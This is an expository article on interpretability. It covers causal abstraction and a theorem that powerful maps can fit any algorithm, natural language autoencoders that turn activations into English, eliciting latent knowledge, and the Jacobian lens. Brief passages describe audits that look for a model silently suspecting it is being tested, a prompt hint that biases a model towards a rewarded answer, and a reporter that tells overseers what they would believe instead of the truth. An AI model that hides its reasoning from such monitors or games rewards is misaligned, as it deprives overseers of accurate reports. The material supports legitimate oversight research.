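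4. They measure IIA on interventions that they did not use for the fitting.

In the original method, φ was linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

### A lookup table that finds any variable

A tiny invented network shows why the choice of φ matters. It takes two bits, a and b, and has two neurons with random weights that nobody has trained:

h₁ = max(0, 0.7a − 0.4b + 0.1)
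h₂ = max(0, 0.2a + 0.9b)

The network answers 1 if h₂ is larger than h₁, and 0 otherwise. By luck, its answer always equals b. The four possible inputs produce four different activations, so a lookup table with four entries can read any of the 16 possible yes-or-no variables on two bits from them, including whether both bits are 1 and whether the bits differ (XOR).

A lookup table can also pass the intervention test. For example, a roundabout algorithm could first compute the XOR of a and b, then answer 1 if the XOR differs from a. Its answer is always b, like the network's. Changing the XOR flips the answer, so for each input the map needs an activation that stands for "this input, but with the opposite XOR". This can be any vector that no input produces, as long as the network gives the flipped answer for it.

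| Input (a, b) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Answer | XOR | Answer with opposite XOR | Activation chosen to stand for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (0.4, 1.1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |

With this table as the map, IIA is 100%, even though the network never computes XOR on the way to its answer. Whoever wrote the table computed XOR and chose the last column to produce the right answers.

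### The theorem and its proof

Sutter and colleagues proved that a map like this exists whenever five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
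- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability one, if we ignore numerical rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold for most of them in practice.

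The proof generalises the two-bit table:

1. The inputs form a list, so the activations they produce at a given layer do too. A coordinate can take any real value, and there are far more real numbers than any list can hold. A reversible map can therefore give each activation its own distinct value on every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and with it the value of every variable.
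2. An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different runs. Each combination contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer.
3. The map sends each new combination back to an activation that no input produces and that leads the network to this answer. Such activations never run out, because if one activation clearly leads to an answer, so do all those close enough to it.
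4. The same construction works at each later layer, where the spare coordinates preserve the values of earlier variables.

These steps work regardless of how the network gets its answers. They require only that the network keeps inputs distinct and can produce the needed answers when given the right activations. The map supplies everything else needed to fit the algorithm.

The theorem's last condition excludes random networks that fail the task, so the evidence about those networks is purely experimental. The theorem also shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network and its inputs.

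### Maps that researchers can actually learn

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see what can be learned. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used linear transformations, and the most powerful used RevNets, which are neural networks whose inputs can be computed from their outputs.

They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality until it was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA for both algorithms described above fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find earlier in the network. With RevNets, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. RevNets also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

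A third algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. The RevNet was probably too small, which would explain the result without contradicting the theorem. It could reach over 99% on 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million.

Sutter and colleagues ran one experiment on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. Let A, B and C each be true if a certain pair of objects matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's. With linear maps at that layer, the right formula had a near-perfect score in both networks, while the wrong one scored only about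 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With RevNets, this difference almost disappeared, and both formulas seemed to describe both networks correctly.

The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads text such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task, but RevNets reached 100% IIA on versions of all four with random weights. The largest model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely.

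### Why the maps worked on unseen data

These scores came from separate test data, on which a map that had only memorised its training examples should fail. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalised.

Repeated names explain part of the RevNet's success on the random network. The test sentences for indirect object identification were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model with a separate set of names, the RevNet failed on the random network and still scored perfectly on the trained one. Linear maps also did reasonably well on the trained network. The map for the random network had apparently relied on the names it was fitted to.

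This can't explain the scores above 80% on hierarchical equality, where the objects were random lists of numbers and the test used new ones. A likely explanation is that a random network passes on its input in scrambled form, and that the RevNet learned to unscramble it and compare the objects, which would work on new lists too. If so, the map passed two of the four tests for a translation, since it predicted correctly on new inputs and its interventions worked, but it failed the third because it compared the objects itself.

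### Probes, rocks and automata

Researchers who trained probes had faced a version of this problem years earlier, because a powerful probe can also learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's representations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. A researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 7, and trains the probe to predict these labels. The network's representations should not encode them, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word goes with which label. A probe that predicts parts of speech well and the arbitrary labels badly is better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech than one that does well on both.

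Other researchers proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, this debate never reached a conclusion. Many researchers instead turned to interventions to test what a network uses. The theorem shows that interventions have the same problem, since the conclusion still depends on how powerful the map is.

Philosophers had already raised a version of this worry about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Geiger and colleagues trace these "triviality arguments" to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), with an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. Suppose that an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every minute. If we call its states in minutes one and three "A" and those in minutes two and four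 "B", the rock has run the automaton. If any labelling is allowed, we learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it runs a certain program.

Chalmers answered that an implementation must also match what the program would have done in other circumstances. He added that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the program. The labels on the rock don't cover other circumstances, so they don't qualify. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument because its maps meet causal requirements of this kind. Each variable has its own coordinates, and every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

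### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to keep φ linear, as many researchers do. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search as a search over linear subspaces, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) restricts its maps in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation.

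Restricting the map to be linear worked well in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, where linear maps picked out the formula that a network had learned to use. Another plausible reason for the restriction is that later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

But a network may encode some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store each symbol as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose length gives its position. A linear map cannot separate the symbol from its position. Geiger and colleagues know of no trained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Even the weekdays, which form a circle, lie in a plane that a linear map can find. But this is weak evidence against non-linear encoding, because most searches have assumed linearity.

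Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss what a network does, but if they allow any map, they can find things the network doesn't do.

Linear maps don't entirely remove the danger. In the two-bit network, a weighted sum with a cut-off can find 14 of the 16 variables, all except XOR and its opposite. With a suitable third neuron, it could find all 16. Real networks have thousands of neurons, so a linear map must be tested on many more examples than neurons before its success is good evidence. In the language models, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

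### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results give this some support. An eight-layer RevNet fitted the largest model equally well before and after training, but RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The complexity needed for a good fit fell as the model learned, as we would expect if training makes the variable easier to read.

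It is hard to decide how much to penalize a map for its complexity. If a linear map scores 90% and a two-layer RevNet scores 98%, the theory doesn't determine which is the better translation, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide. The number of layers is also only a rough measure of complexity, which would be even harder to measure for a map that describes activations in written English. Comparisons at a fixed level of complexity avoid much of this problem. If the same kind of map fits a trained network much better than an untrained one, training has changed something, regardless of the right penalty.

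### Requiring the map to preserve structure

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a person if the person gets the same result by translating the function's output as by translating its input and working out the answer independently. They acknowledge that, in principle, every function passes this test with a suitable translation. They therefore require translations to be "sound", meaning that they preserve concepts.

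On their account, a concept consists of a description and all the objects that fit it. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it into "unum" ("one") is unsound because some red objects are not the number one.

This rules out mislabelling, but not the lookup table. The table assigns XOR = 1 to the activations for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the only inputs whose bits differ, so the label matches its objects perfectly. A powerful map can produce this match by itself.

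The framework is more useful for its original purpose of designing models that compute their answers from a small set of known concepts. No one can check a function of 100 black-and-white pixels on every input, because there are about 10³⁰ possible images. If the answer depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) develops a stricter, "mechanism-level" version of causal abstraction, which matches the algorithm's steps as well as its variables to parts of the network. This may not exclude the maps in the theorem, since they might re-encode the steps along with the variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction carries over when a reversible map rewrites the network in new variables. Without limits on the rewriting, a scrambled encoding therefore counts as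 just as good as a tidy one.

### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain areas using the standard statistical methods of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In one demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights could predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive. The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained version, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

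This check would have caught the problem with the RevNets on indirect object identification, since they scored 100% on random networks. A perfect score on a random network shows that the test is uninformative, not that the trained network lacks the variable. The check became informative when Sutter and colleagues also changed the names, because the map then failed on the random network and worked on the trained one.

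*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same trained network equally well, which is a deeper problem. For example, RevNets fitted both formulas for matching pairs to networks that had learned only one.

Researchers can also fix the map before they run the test. Earlier work had identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports interchange interventions on these heads. Swapping the heads that write the answer had the predicted effect 99.5% of the time. Swapping those that hold the intermediate variable did so 64.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. The lower score suggests that the test could detect a mismatch, which a flexible map might have hidden. Even with the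 map fixed, though, a coarser test that swapped the whole circuit at once always scored close to perfect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes another useful control, a check that IIA drops to zero in early layers where the intervention should have no effect.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested the measures themselves in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Pimentel also helped prove the theorem. The team built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, made some of the explanations wrong on purpose, and compared more than thirty measures. Only causal measures that also intervened on the parts an explanation leaves out reliably distinguished correct explanations from wrong ones. IIA checks only the final answer, so even a perfect score does not prove that the intermediate steps are right. The team's own measure, the Causal Abstraction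 Error, passed every test and sometimes needed as few as 30 interventions. But the researchers matched the variables by hand in all ten systems, so the results don't show how well the measure would work with an unrestricted learned map.

### Asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. Even a strange map gives real control over the network in principle, and they are willing to call that implementation, but they deny that every implementation explains something. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing "same" and "different", the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A map that depends on a list of familiar inputs does not support this kind of prediction.

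Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question that gives a price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues also say that even RevNets could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but RevNets learned near-perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

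The experiment with new names supports their view, because only the map for the trained network still worked on them. But how different the test inputs must be depends on what the map can do without the network. If the RevNets used for hierarchical equality had learned to compare the lists of numbers on their own, testing them on new lists would not have revealed it.

Testing on new inputs also cannot show which of two equivalent formulas a network uses, such as "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", because they agree on every possible input. Only interventions can show this, and they did so only when the map was simple.

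## Putting a model's activations into English

A translation into ordinary prose would be the easiest to use. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn a language model's activations into English. The first, from May, uses two entire language models as the translation map, so the theorem on powerful maps is a reason for caution about its results. The second, from July, uses one table of numbers per layer and produces only a ranked list of words.

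### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the first method a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. One model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes the text. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the text and outputs a vector that should match the activation. Both start as copies of the model the researchers want to understand. The verbalizer's prompt is a request to explain a vector, with the activation in place of one word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

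Training reduces the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor makes from the text. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

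where h̄ is the average activation. Answering with h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If answering with h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer could write gibberish, as long as the reconstructor learned to decode it. In some early experiments, the texts became garbled while the score went up.

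To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude sees the passages but not the activations. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

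The main training needs no summaries. It repeats the following steps:

1. The researchers take a batch of activations from the model.
2. The verbalizer writes texts about each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and the squared distance to the original activation is the error.
4. An ordinary training step adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer so that texts with small errors become more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its earlier way of writing.

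The FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the researchers evaluated. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts are related to what the model does next by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit.

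The researchers edited this text by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's own activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

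Adding a vector made from a text about mice might only make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and added the resulting vector at a single position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not work through Anthropic's public interface.

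Anthropic has used both of its methods to audit models, for example by looking for signs that a model suspected it was being tested when its output didn't mention this.

### False details

NLA texts often contain false statements about the input. In the rhyme experiment, they quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

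Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from such texts and compare them with the input. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying individual false claims.

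In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though false claims should mislead the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the standard training made texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details.

The same paper identifies a weakness in the reward, which is that the reconstructor must output a single vector even if a text fits several activations. Suppose, for example, that "the topic is colour" fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, while "the topic is music" fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The best single output for either text is the midpoint, (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the activation is (1, 0), the false text about music therefore gets the same reward as the true text about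 colour. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, estimates the whole range of activations that fit a text. Under its estimates, (1, 0) would be likely given the text about colour and very unlikely given the one about music. On three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the texts reveal, for example, that a hint has misled the model. All their measures improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. They also reduced the number of false claims with several extensions to the method, including one that lets NLAs use activations from more than one layer and position.

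### Eliciting latent knowledge

People can check claims about the input by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model is thinking, which are the main reason to build an NLA.

The Alignment Research Center posed a general version of this difficulty in 2021, under the name of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a network predicts what a security camera will show. A thief has swapped a diamond for a fake that looks identical on camera, and the network's activations encode the swap. Researchers train a second network, called the reporter, to answer questions about the room from those activations. They can reward only the answers that they are able to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

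- A direct translator gives the answer that the first network's activations encode, which here is that the diamond is gone.
- A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe, which here is that the diamond is still there.

The two differ only when people judge incorrectly, which is when a translation would be most useful. Training on cases that people judge correctly therefore cannot distinguish between them.

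There are reasons to fear that training would produce the simulator. A network that learns from human writing needs to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. It can better predict when someone will write "tree" if it has learned that a good plastic tree will fool them. The network may therefore clearly represent what people would call a tree but classify plants quite differently itself. If its other concepts are also far from human ones, translating them directly could be complicated, and simulating a person could be easier to learn.

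Activation oracles are similar to the reporter in this story. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Training requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. In one dataset, each conversation starts with an instruction that determines how the assistant will behave, and the questions are about activations from that conversation. The researchers have to hope that the oracle also answers correctly when nobody knows the answer.

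Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles built from verbalizers that had already gone through NLA training did better than oracles built directly from Opus 4.6. However, training the model to reproduce the words before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well. Rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percent in either direction. One oracle, given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks, confidently produced an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activation. An NLA receives no question, so its texts are somewhat stronger evidence when they mention something unexpected.

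### Whether the warm start invites simulation

The warm start of NLA training comes close to rewarding text for pleasing a human reader, which the main stage does not do. Claude writes the summaries from the passages alone, so they record what an informed reader would expect a language model to be thinking, and the verbalizer learns to write what that reader would write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, about which Claude might have more preconceptions, but they did not study the effect carefully.

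The later training corrects an expected but wrong statement only if the statement makes the reconstruction worse. The round trip does rule out texts unrelated to the activation, which would score about 0. The rise in score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 also suggests that the texts gain information the summaries lacked, although part of the rise may come from a better reconstructor.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could still share a private meaning for a word. If both treated "rewarded" as "penalized" and the reverse, the loss would be the same. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But a consistent swap of two meanings could survive translation into French. The experiment with odd and even numbers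 is better evidence against such a swap, because changing "rewarded" to "penalized" moved the model's choices in the direction expected from the words' ordinary meanings.

A text can also score well by describing the input. The reconstructor contains the same kind of layers that produced the activation, so it could recompute much of the activation from enough of the original passage. Some NLA texts quote the input, but they are limited to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many inputs are too long to copy in full. Even so, the reconstructor might do well with an accurate description of the input and a conventional guess about the model's thoughts. It would then be doing work that the third test for a translation forbids the map to do.

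The verbalizer raises the same concern, because it is a whole language model and might make inferences that the original model never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying possibility, but they think it is less likely than with a method that reads the full conversation, because the verbalizer receives only one activation.

The warm start therefore makes human simulation more likely, but it also keeps the words close to their ordinary meanings. Interventions offer the best protection, but each one tests a single claim, and the successful ones concern rhymes and rewards, which people understand well. These successes do not show how an NLA would describe something its readers are wrong about.

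### The Jacobian lens

The second method identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, instead of describing the activation in sentences. It uses no second language model and no human labels.

A model's last layer is already easy to put into words, because the model chooses its next token by multiplying the final vector by a fixed matrix, W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. An older method called the logit lens applies W to vectors from layers before the last. It works quite well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often produces meaningless fragments, because the layers do not all represent things in the same directions.

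Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference. They measure how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text:

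J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then scores every token for an activation h:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)).

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

To illustrate the correction without these last two steps, suppose that activations have only two entries. The final layer represents "spider" by (1, 0) and "legs" by (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two entries. An activation of (0, 5) in a middle layer will therefore become (5, 0). The logit lens would translate it as "legs", while the J-lens applies the swap first and translates it as "spider".

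The average matters because a direction can promote a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. Averaging keeps the directions that generally make the model more likely to output the word, now or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". They also repeated the test of planning in poetry. After a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

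On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The J-space and its small share of activity

At each layer, the lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation may be expressible as a weighted sum of these directions in many different ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space is the nearest such sum, and the rest lies outside it.

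The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the middle layers, lens directions beyond about the 25th typically improved the reconstruction no more than random ones did. With 25 directions, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

The small part of a concept's vector that lies in the J-space has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers computed vectors for many concepts from the model's activations when it was about to discuss them. Typically, only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports, and tried to replace that item with another. Swapping only the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the much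 larger part outside it, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words, so their influence on its reports partly follows from that choice. Their effect on reasoning is more informative. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers split the representation of that step in the same way, into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers.

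### What fails when the J-space is suppressed

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

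"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the exchange made no difference. As with a probe, finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines of text correctly, as does Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks line length along a twisting curve. No numbers appear in Sonnet 4.5's J-space while it does this. When the researchers asked for the length of a particular line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Moving the numbers in the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same intervention didn't change where the model ordinarily broke lines.

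The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. The table shows the effect of the strongest version on Sonnet 4.5.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
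| Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step, analogies, trivia questions, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

Accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps stored the intermediate results instead.

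Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the tasks that still work without the J-space "automatic" and those that fail "flexible". The distinction fits the Spanish example well, but they cannot yet predict whether a new task will be automatic or flexible. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for language models. The finding that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition.

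The lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its lists make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Even a clear list does not show how its concepts fit together. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without combining them into a statement, a problem Chalmers pointed out in lists of features.

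### A workspace for thought

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems, without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it for speech, planning and reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

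Anthropic published responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, the use of one representation by many processes, and the division between deliberate and routine tasks. They are also impressed that training produced this organisation without anyone designing it.

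They also list important differences. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, while information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. The theory predicts specialised neurons, but the J-space consists of directions in the same neurons that carry the model's other information. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

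The model also seemed to have a larger capacity than people, who can hold only three or four items in mind, but many of its 25 active directions are related. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, the Anthropic team gave the model mixtures of two country names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from the start of the middle layers they represented one country or the other.

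In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but they are not convinced that these form one unified system. The wide influence of the lens directions might partly reflect the researchers' method, which looks for directions with large effects. They remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences. The claim they accept is enough for translation, because it implies that a model can put some of its representations into words far more easily than others.

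### Tests on open models

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, tried to reproduce the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

- Exchanging lens directions changed the model's reports, though only weakly.
- The tests in several languages worked, as did a test in which the model had to recognise a misspelt word.
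- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks that mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.
- The questions with an unspoken intermediate step gave an ambiguous result.

The last result matters because these questions are the main evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" for another country could change the capital the model names without any intermediate reasoning. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the test couldn't distinguish the two possibilities in Qwen because the questions it could answer were too easy.

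The article *J-Space* (2026) reports a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the reading but not the intervention.

Qwen also shows how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Many Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen, and Nanda's team found that the tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared when a sentence was ambiguous, as in the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally recognised the joke, but it praised the nutritional value of eggs when the team pushed its activations away from these tokens. The results are preliminary, and the team chose the prompts by hand. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, which the lens would miss because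 no single English token expresses them.

### Processing outside the reach of words

Most of the variance in a model's activations lies outside the J-space. This doesn't mean that 90% of a model's thinking is inexpressible, because variance is a poor measure of importance, as the J-space itself shows. The experiments on Spanish text and line lengths are stronger evidence that some processing can't be put into words, because useful processing continued unchanged when the corresponding words were altered or absent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's items pointed along the J-space. The others mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping.

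This need not conflict with the NLA results, where English texts were enough to reconstruct 60 to 80% of the variance, because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. The J-space figure counts only what a sum of a few word directions reproduces. An NLA's reconstructor passes the text through many layers of a language model, which can regenerate grammatical and other details that the text doesn't mention, just as someone with a map can find a house's coordinates from its street address. A high FVE therefore does not mean that the text describes most of what the activation represents.

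A high FVE does not guarantee that the text covers the most important part, either. Even at an FVE of 0.8, the unexplained 20% of the variance is larger than the J-space's entire share. In principle, an NLA could reconstruct the rest of the activation well and still omit the unspoken step that an answer depends on.

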